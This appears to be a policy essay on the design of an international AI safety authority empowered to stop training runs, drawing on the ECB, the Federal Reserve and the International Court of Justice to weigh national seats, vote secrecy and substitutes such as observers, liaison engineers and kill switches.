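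In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). He could still appeal. The earlier judgment may still have been right, because the EU court had considered only whether Latvia had enough evidence to justify the ban. Rules that protect honest members from their governments can also keep corrupt ones in office. Slovakia's governor, Peter Kažimír, still headed his central bank in August 2025 while appealing a bribery conviction, Bloomberg Law reported in *ECB's Kazimir Appeals Bribery Conviction at Slovak Supreme Court* (2025).

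The EU court ruled 372 days after the Latvian ban, which would be far too late for a safety authority with only days to decide. A government could arrest or suspend a member from its own country the night before a vote. The project's treaty could let that member keep voting, by video if necessary, until the panel that hears removal cases had seen the evidence.

### Secret votes and public speeches

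The statute forbids Governing Council members from taking instructions and governments from trying to influence them. Members vote as individuals in confidential meetings, and the ECB does not publish how each of them voted. Governors need this secrecy more than Board members do, because many can seek another term from the government that chose them. Boris Vujčić, for example, was in his third term as Croatia's governor when finance ministers picked him as the ECB's vice-president in January 2026 (Mealha, 2026, *Croatia's central bank chief nominated as next ECB vice president*). This is consistent with the judicial trilemma, in which secrecy protects people who can be reappointed.

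The Council usually looks for consensus instead of counting votes, so its members may influence a decision more by arguing than by voting. Outsiders learn of a dissent mainly when someone chooses to mention it. In September 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said that one member had disagreed with a new bond-buying programme. He did not name the member, but reporters easily identified Jens Weidmann, the head of Germany's central bank, who had opposed it publicly. Known dissents are a skewed sample, because governors have more reason to publicise a disagreement that pleases people at home than one that annoys them.

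Hayo and Méon (2013), in *Behind Closed Doors*, used the ECB's interest rates to infer whether members pursued national or euro-area aims. They estimated the rate each member would want if they cared only about their own country, and the rate they would want if they cared about the whole euro area. They then combined these rates under several decision rules, including voting, bargaining and dominance by the president, and compared the results with the actual rates. National aims fitted better, and the best match came from a model in which members bargained for their own countries, with influence in proportion to the size of their economies.

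This method cannot see much, as a simple example shows. Suppose each governor wants

rate = *a* + *b* × national inflation + *c* × national output gap

where the output gap measures how far the economy is running above or below its normal capacity. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the same everywhere, the average of these rates, weighted by the size of each economy, is almost exactly

*a* + *b* × euro-area inflation + *c* × euro-area output gap

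A council whose members represented only their own countries would then set nearly the same interest rate as a council that cared only about the euro area. Researchers can tell the two apart only if countries respond differently to inflation and output, and researchers must estimate those differences too.

Speeches give more detail about individuals. *The (Home) Bias of European Central Bankers* used software to score how strongly 1,618 speeches by Council members, from 1999 to April 2014, leaned towards higher rates. The speakers' own preferences and differences in growth forecasts between euro countries both helped explain why scores varied between speakers. An earlier draft found that national conditions influenced the speeches central bankers gave at home but not those they gave abroad. They may have been adapting to their audience, in which case their speeches at home would exaggerate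 how much national conditions influenced their votes.

Heinemann and Kemper (2026), in *ECB Council Members' Objectives and Public Debt at Home*, examined 4,680 speeches from 1997 to mid-2024, 2,196 of them by governors. A language model scored how much each speech dealt with stable prices, the ECB's main task, and with five other aims, such as financial stability and the distribution of income. It also scored which of these aims the speaker favoured. They then compared each country with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole euro area each year. When public debt rose in a governor's country, the governor tended to talk less about stable prices, more about other aims and more favourably about low interest rates. The shift was clearest for income distribution. Governments with growing debts may choose a different kind of governor, but this explained only part of the result.

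The scores are rough. The model rated whether speakers wanted higher or lower interest rates on a scale only two points wide, and it came within half a point of human readers in 68 percent of test passages. Large countries' governors also gave far more of the speeches. A more basic problem is that governors have national jobs as well as their ECB roles. A governor whose country is in recession may talk about inequality because people there expect it, and then vote for what the euro area needs.

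Even so, speeches weaken the protection of a secret vote, because a governor who wants another term can use them to show loyalty without revealing any vote. Members of a safety authority should therefore say nothing in public about a training run until the authority has published its decision.

### The Federal Reserve's public votes

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has a similar mixture of members and publishes their votes. Seven of the 12 votes belong to a board in Washington, whose members the US president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other five belong to presidents of regional banks, who are chosen by their banks' directors with the Washington board's approval. The New York bank's president always votes, and the other 11 share four votes in a yearly rotation.

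Meade and Sheets found that regional unemployment influenced how members of the U.S. Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voted. In their 2002 working paper, the link was stronger for the Washington board than for the regional presidents, although the board's members represent no region. Other research has found little regional bias in members' preferred interest rates.

Researchers found that the number and tone of regional presidents' speeches between 1994 and 2013 followed economic conditions in each president's region, especially in years when that president had a vote. The pattern was stronger still after dissents and among voters with more at stake in their careers. Because the pattern was stronger in voting years, presidents do not seem to have used speeches to make up for having no vote. This suggests that members who speak for their regions also vote with them in mind, which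 gives some support to using speeches as evidence about the ECB.

Public votes can also understate disagreement, because a member who disagrees only mildly often votes with the majority. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts after five years, which show what such members argued before voting with the majority. The ECB's published accounts of its meetings do not name the speakers. If a safety authority keeps its votes secret for some years, it should later release the members' provisional votes and arguments as well, since the final vote may not show the most useful disagreements.

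### The appointments of 2026

A candidate for the Board needs the support of at least 16 of the 21 euro countries, representing at least 65 percent of the euro area's population, according to the Council of the EU's *Appointment of the European Central Bank executive board*. Germany and France have about 42 percent of that population, so together they can block any candidate.

All six candidates for the vice-presidency in January 2026 came from smaller states, because Germany, France, Italy and Spain put no one forward while they waited for more important posts. Croatia's Vujčić beat the favourite, Finland's Olli Rehn, and both of the European Parliament's preferred candidates. He became the first Board member from a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later, according to Central Banking's *Croatia's Vujčić to replace de Guindos as ECB vice-president*.

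The more important posts came up in the autumn. Christine Lagarde, the French president of the ECB, announced that she would leave in February 2027, and two other Board members were also due to go. The chair of the euro countries' finance ministers said that leaders might fill all three seats together to make agreement easier (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). By mid-November, France and Germany were reportedly close to a deal (Euronews, *France and Germany near deal*, 2026). Only Laurence Boone of France and Markus Brunnermeier of Germany were candidates for the two ordinary seats when nominations closed on 20 November (The Brussels Times, *France and Germany candidates set for crucial ECB leadership vote*, 2026).

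On 26 November the leaders chose both of them, and chose Spain's Pablo Hernández de Cos over Klaas Knot of the Netherlands as president. The leaders still have to consult the European Parliament and the Governing Council before finalizing the appointments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council seeks Hernández de Cos as ECB president* (2026). If all three take office, the Board from June 2027 will have one member each from Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Croatia. The five countries whose governors vote most often will then also hold five of the six seats.

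States compete for particular jobs as well as seats. The statute provides for only a president, a vice-president and four other members, but Germany put Brunnermeier forward as chief economist, according to The Irish Times' *Germany nominates Markus Brunnermeier to succeed Philip Lane as chief economist* (2026). The chief economist proposes interest rate changes to the rest of the Council. The equivalent job in a safety authority would be writing the assessment of the test results.

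The large states' seats on the Executive Board rest on custom, like the permanent members' seats at the International Court of Justice. When Draghi became president in 2011, Italy had two Board members and France had none. After pressure from the French and Italian governments, Italy's Lorenzo Bini Smaghi resigned about 17 months before his term was due to end, and a French economist joined the Board. No government could have dismissed him, but the rules on dismissal do not stop governments from persuading a member to leave.

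Lagarde's departure shows another weakness of fixed terms, which is that resigning early can change who chooses the successor. She has said that she wants to speak more freely about matters other than monetary policy. But leaving nine months early also lets leaders choose her successor while Emmanuel Macron is still France's president, and before an election that Marine Le Pen might win, as ABC News noted in *Spain's former central bank head chosen as next European Central Bank president* (2026). Her successor will get a full eight years, so her resignation also changes the dates of later appointments, which would not happen if replacements served only the rest of the original term.

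### Whether joint appointment changes behaviour

Board members have good reasons to favor their home countries less than governors do. They work full time for the ECB, cannot be reappointed and have no national institution to run. But there is little evidence that they behave differently. Heinemann and Kemper's main finding concerns governors and does not establish that Board members are free of national bias. Meade and Sheets' result for the US Federal Reserve suggests the opposite, though American regions are not countries and Federal Reserve Board members do not owe their seats to regional governments.

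Two German resignations in 2011 also suggest that the method of appointment does not fully determine how members act. Axel Weber, whom Germany alone had chosen to run its central bank, and Jürgen Stark, whom the euro states had jointly appointed to the Board, both resigned after opposing the ECB's bond purchases. They seem to have kept a shared outlook despite being appointed in different ways.

Joint appointment can also favour candidates who suit an interest that most governments share, even though the member chosen does not depend on any one government. ABC News reported that analysts at Commerzbank, a German bank, classed Hernández de Cos as leaning towards low interest rates, and that one of them thought many indebted governments would prefer such a president. In an AI project, governments could share an interest in finishing the model.

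### Small steps and a single stop

When a committee sets a number, one biased member can have only a small effect. Suppose nine members average their preferred interest rates, and eight follow the evidence while one asks for 0.9 percentage points less. The result is only 0.1 points too low, and the committee can correct it at a later meeting. A safety authority deciding whether to stop a training run has only two options, so a biased member either makes no difference or decides the outcome.

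Consensus also works differently in a safety authority than in a central bank. Central bankers who disagree can agree on a smaller change now and return to the question later, but an AI training run continues while a safety authority looks for a compromise.

The project could make its decisions more like the ECB's by dividing each run into stages and voting after each stage. The next table uses the earlier odds of 70 and 30 percent and assumes three votes, each based on new evidence. Five of the nine members must vote to stop for the run to end.

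| Members who always vote to continue | Dangerous run stopped, one vote | Dangerous run stopped, three votes | Safe run stopped, one vote | Safe run stopped, three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99.9% | 10% | 27% |
| Two | 65% | 96% | 3% | 8% |

Voting three times makes up for most of the harm that two loyal members do, but with nine open-minded members it nearly triples the false alarms. The gain also depends on new evidence. If members see the same flawed test result at all three votes, they will probably make the same mistake each time. A stop at the third vote may also come after the model has already become dangerous.

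The project would still have to decide how many members of each kind to have. Governors hold 15 of the ECB's 21 votes, equivalent to six or seven of nine. Having only four national members would give the jointly chosen members a majority. But if the four national members always voted to continue, a single ballot would stop a dangerous run only if all five jointly chosen members recognised the danger, which has a 17 percent chance under the earlier odds.

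## Whether states need a national on the body to accept its veto

Four national members out of nine can prevent most stops, so a project needs a good reason to include them. The usual reason is to win governments' consent. A government that joins lets outsiders halt work on a technology it may consider vital to its security and economy. Before agreeing, it will want someone it trusts to see the evidence, explain how a stop would affect the country and report home on whether the others decided fairly. That report matters most when the decision goes against the state. A minister defending an expensive stop in parliament can then say that the country's own expert read the test results and found the process fair, which would be much more convincing than a foreign chair's assurance.

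*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues more broadly for representation, on the grounds that developing countries carry heavy burdens under rules they hardly influenced. Only seven of the UN's 193 members have taken part in all seven of the main international initiatives on AI governance, while 118, mostly in the global south, have taken part in none. A government has less reason to defend a decision in which it had no part, although absence from these initiatives does not prove that a country would reject the resulting rules.

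The case against such seats is that, besides reassurance, they give a government a vote, early warning of what the other members think, and a person who can denounce the decision with inside knowledge. The government may not plan to use these, but it probably will when a veto threatens something it cares about. If every government then asks for the same protection, the authority moves towards the Soviet troika, in which nobody could act without each bloc's consent.

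The earlier odds show roughly when it makes sense to give the host state seats in return for its consent. Suppose the project can stop runs only if the host state joins, and the host is certain to join if it can fill some seats with people who always vote to continue. With nine open-minded members, the authority stops a dangerous run 90 percent of the time. The last column shows how likely the host must be to stay out without those seats before giving them to it becomes the better choice.

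| Seats for members who always vote to continue | Dangerous run stopped if the host joins | Risk of losing the host that justifies the seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 11% |
| 2 | 65% | 28% |
| 3 | 42% | 53% |
| 4 | 17% | 81% |

One seat is therefore a small concession if it persuades the host to join. Four seats make sense only if the host would almost certainly refuse otherwise. By this measure, a veto is never worth granting, because the authority could not then stop any run the host wanted to finish. The calculation assumes that a seat secures the host's consent, but the history of international courts gives reason to doubt this.

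### Accepting a court with and without a judge

A state can accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in advance, which lets other states that have done the same sue it without its agreement in each case. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts it today, although the other four (China, France, Russia and the United States) have each had a judge on the Court for most of the past 40 years.

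According to a draft American statement from December 1984, in the Reagan Library's *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, 43 of the UN's 159 members then accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Of the 16 judges hearing Nicaragua's case against the United States, 11 came from countries that did not accept that jurisdiction. The other five came from five different countries that did, so 38 states had accepted the Court's authority without having a national among the judges.

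Countries did not need a judge of their own to accept compulsory jurisdiction, and having one did not guarantee that they would. Fifteen countries had a judge, since two of the 16 judges were French. Five of those 15 (33 percent) had accepted, compared with 38 of the other 144 (26 percent). If one of the five had not accepted, the two rates would have been almost equal.

These figures may understate how much seats matter. Most of the 43 states had attached reservations that limited what they accepted. Each also knew that it could appoint an ad hoc judge to the case if another state sued it. A safety authority without national seats would offer no such guarantee.

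The United States was one of the five countries with both a judge on the International Court of Justice and an acceptance of its compulsory jurisdiction. Nicaragua sued it in 1984 for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, heard the case to the end, as the Court's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) records, but his presence did not keep his government in the case. After the Court decided in November 1984 that it had jurisdiction, the United States announced that it would take no further part, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it would end its acceptance.

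The draft's main objections were that the Court lacked jurisdiction and that judges could not settle an armed conflict. But Washington also refused to show sensitive intelligence to a court with "two judges from Warsaw Pact nations" (the Soviet-led military alliance). Schwebel could have told Washington how his colleagues handled the evidence, but he could not have kept it from the Polish and Soviet judges. A state with secrets may therefore care more about who else sits on the body than about whether its own national does.

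The draft also quoted dissenting judges who had called the ruling on jurisdiction "untenable" and "astonishing". Schwebel was among the dissenters. A national who can assure a government that a process was fair can also tell it that the process was unfair, and a dissent then gives the government respectable grounds for defying the decision.

The United States was happier with the five-judge chamber that had just drawn its maritime boundary with Canada, and the draft praised that chamber. All five judges came from Western countries. But the choice of judges was only one of several differences between the cases. The two governments had also agreed to bring the boundary dispute, and it concerned fishing grounds and the seabed rather than a war.

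Britain continued to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice after losing its judge in the 2017 election. By the time Dapo Akande takes his seat in February 2027, it will have gone nine years without one. It did not withdraw even in 2019, when the Court advised by 13 votes to one that it should give up the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. This is good evidence that a state can tolerate losing its national, but Britain's acceptance is narrow. Its declaration excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries. In February 2017, while it still had a judge, it also excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers accepted jurisdiction and took part. A few months earlier, Britain had won a case about nuclear disarmament only because the Court's president broke an even split among the judges. France also had a judge when it ended its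 own acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests.

Both governments put nuclear weapons outside the Court's jurisdiction while their own nationals sat on it. If they came to see frontier AI the same way, a seat on a safety authority would do little to persuade them to accept its veto. But a joint project, unlike the ICJ, can make accepting the veto a condition of sharing in the model and its profits.

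### The judgment of 1966

South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate and imposed apartheid there. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued it in 1960, and in 1962 the ICJ narrowly allowed the case to proceed. In July 1966 the court ruled that the two countries had no legal right or interest in the claims, so it never decided whether South Africa had broken its obligations. The judges had split evenly, and the president cast the deciding vote, as Venzke notes in *Public Interests in the International Court of Justice*.

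Two of the judges in the case were African. Isaac Forster of Senegal was a member of the Court, and Ethiopia and Liberia had jointly appointed a Nigerian, Louis Mbanefo, as their ad hoc judge. Both dissented. The two countries had a trusted person who saw the evidence and took part in the deliberations, as advocates of national seats recommend, but this did not reconcile them to the result.

The absence of another judge, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, made matters worse. He had stepped aside from the case, and his vote would have broken the seven-to-seven tie. Kattan (2014), in *Decolonizing the International Court of Justice*, describes his recusal as forced and as part of a struggle with the Court's Australian president, Percy Spender. In a safety authority, a dispute over who must step aside could likewise damage trust more than an unbalanced membership would, especially if the chair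 had a say in the decision.

That October, the UN's budget committee considered giving the Court an extra $72,500, part of it for ad hoc judges. African states opposed the increase as a group, and the committee rejected it by 40 votes to 27, with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 1124th Meeting* (1966). Cameroon's delegate asked what African countries stood to gain from a body hostile to their interests. Kenya's delegate said he objected to the judges first finding that Ethiopia and Liberia could bring the case and then ruling that they could not, rather than to losing. Argentina and Norway warned against cutting an institution's funds because of an unwelcome decision. The rejection was largely symbolic, since the Court had already spent most of the money.

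The complaint soon extended to the Court's membership. In a discussion published by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, one speaker asked for a study of how well the Court represented the world's main legal systems. *The International Court of Justice During the Battle for International Law (1955–1975)* reports that many states saw the Court as a "white man's court", and that the judgment affected later elections and efforts to change the Court's membership. Charles Onyeama of Nigeria won a seat that November.

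It is hard to say how many cases the Court lost because of the judgment, since states had already brought it no new ones from 1963 to 1966. Its later recovery could be due to its new judges or to its rulings, because both changed in the same period. In 1971, with Zafrulla Khan as president, the Court advised that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal. In 1986 it ruled for Nicaragua against the United States, which helped restore developing countries' confidence.

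Kenya's complaint is the most useful one for a safety authority because the authority could avoid giving cause for it. If the authority stopped one state's run but let another's continue after the same test result, the first state would suspect bias regardless of who sat on the body. A member from that state could describe the discussion to its government, but could not make the two decisions consistent.

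The UN's panel on AI is a weaker test because it has no power to stop anything. Mexico praised the panel's geographic balance, but the United States still objected to its mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also reports that Britain urged the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee much as the United States had objected to the Warsaw Pact judges.

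None of these cases isolates the effect of having a seat. A joint project could test that effect before settling its treaty. Officials from each state would read about the same fictional decision to stop a run, but the account would vary at random in whether a compatriot had voted, observed without voting, or been absent. If officials trusted the decision almost as much when a compatriot observed as when one voted, the project could offer states observer status instead of voting seats. Their answers would still be an imperfect guide to what their governments would do with a real model at stake.

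### Membership clauses in AI proposals

Proposals for AI institutions differ on how much control states need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban the largest training runs instead of pooling them in a joint project. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body whose director they jointly appointed and could recall. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both countries, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

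Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If each inspector has a 70 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous run and a 30 percent chance of objecting to a safe one, they would block 91 percent of dangerous runs but also 51 percent of safe ones. The technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour during a run, but the draft's general veto appears to cover this order too, so a state could cancel a pause of its own run. Giving the two powers control would therefore make it harder both to start a run and to pause one.

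Forethought would give a board seat to every country that supplied more than 1 percent of the investment. Votes would be proportional to investment, and the United States would have 52 percent, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but its draft treaty text omits this. Deploying a model counts as a major decision, but stopping a training run is not listed as one. The American representative could apparently outvote all the others on whether to stop a run, unless the project's scaling policy, which needs a two-thirds majority, set the conditions for stopping. If outvoted, the partners would have to rely on their kill switches.

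This weighting has a precedent in Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that member states' votes in the original organisation depended on how much they used the system, and that a private American company managed it for 15 years. States accepted unequal power in return for a service they wanted, but losing a vote over a satellite network did not expose them to dangers comparable to those of AI.

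Forethought's choice of founders also shows that leaving one state out can help bring another in. Forethought does not propose China as a founder because it presumes that Washington would refuse, and it leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. It concedes that the resulting group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people.

Hausenloy and colleagues rely least on national seats to win states' acceptance. They would select their facility's researchers by expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with international representation "as possible". They expect states to join for the economic benefits and greater safety, even without access to the most sensitive research. That may be right for countries with no AI industry to lose, but they set political feasibility aside and so do not test the claim.

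CFG argues for open political control by a board of government representatives, because a body that only looked neutral would invite covert influence. This is a serious objection to members who serve in a personal capacity, since everyone at least knows whom a political representative serves. But representatives can still vote out of loyalty to their governments when that loyalty is public. CFG itself worries that countries would favour projects that helped their own industries, and it would limit the board to major strategic questions and leave daily operations to the staff.

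Ordering a stop is a major decision that cannot wait for ministers to meet, so CFG proposes settling most of it beforehand. The board would approve a framework that set capability thresholds and the safety measures required at each one. An expert board and the director of security would then make sure that the staff followed it.

### Substitutes for a seat

A project could separate the things a national member provides and offer most of them without the vote.

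| Arrangement | Sees the evidence | Can argue the state's case | Can report on the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| National with a vote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place on a governing council | Not during a run | Before the run | Only afterwards |
| Observer | Yes | If the rules allow | Yes |
| Published reasons | In part | No | In part |
| Liaison engineers | Yes | On technical points | On the tests |
| Right to a hearing | Enough to reply | Yes | In part |

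Every state could have a place on a governing council that appointed the members and decided in advance which test results would require a stop. States would share responsibility for the rules before they knew whom the rules would hurt. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a similar division at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, where governments help define the questions and experts assess the evidence. It argues that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policy. Governments also review those bodies' drafts, which adds to the years that the reports take, so a safety authority would have to keep the council's work outside the run. The council should have no power to recall members or reverse a stop, because governments would otherwise press their demands there.

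Observers would be the closest substitute for a national member. Scher and colleagues would let selected states join the council's debates and see sensitive information, but not vote. An observer could still do harm by persuasion, since a member who always followed the host's observer would be as damaging as one loyal to the host. To limit this risk, observers could speak while the authority heard evidence but stay silent while the members deliberated. They could still report on the whole process, though a state that feared spying might object to a rival's observer as strongly as to a rival's member.

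Published reasons would help most with the complaint that Kenya made in 1966. The authority could state which agreed threshold a model had crossed and explain any difference from earlier decisions. Details that might help someone misuse the model could go in a confidential version for governments. Reasons alone would not persuade a state that distrusted the tests, because it could not tell whether the evaluators had described the tests honestly.

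Liaison engineers could address that doubt by repeating the decisive test on the same saved copy of the model. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have the technical body share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing so that each could check for itself. A minister whose own engineers had reproduced an alarming result would have stronger grounds for accepting a stop than one who had only a national member's word. Small states could share a team. The engineers would have to work on the project's equipment and under its supervision, because UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows how a government can spy through the technical help it lends. Failure to reproduce the result should not automatically lift a stop, because a state could then end one by running the test badly.

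A right to be heard is easy to grant and removes an obvious grievance. In the Nicaragua case, El Salvador asked to intervene at the jurisdiction stage, and the Court turned it down without a hearing. The American draft used this as evidence of unfairness. A safety authority could hear any participating state that asked, but the run should pause in the meantime, because otherwise the host would gain from every extra day of argument. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's director could make urgent changes to some limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. An AI project could use a shorter version. A result above an agreed threshold would pause the run for 48 hours, states would have the first 24 to respond, and the members would vote before the pause ended.

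These arrangements might satisfy most partners, but perhaps not the host, which has the most to lose and can use force to defy a vote. If the host insists on a voting member, the project should ask in return for something that makes a stop easier to enforce. Suppose that without a seat the host would obey 80 percent of votes to stop. The authority would then halt 72 percent of dangerous runs. If the host had one seat and always voted to continue, but accepted shared kill switches that made 95 percent of votes to stop effective, the authority would halt 77 percent.
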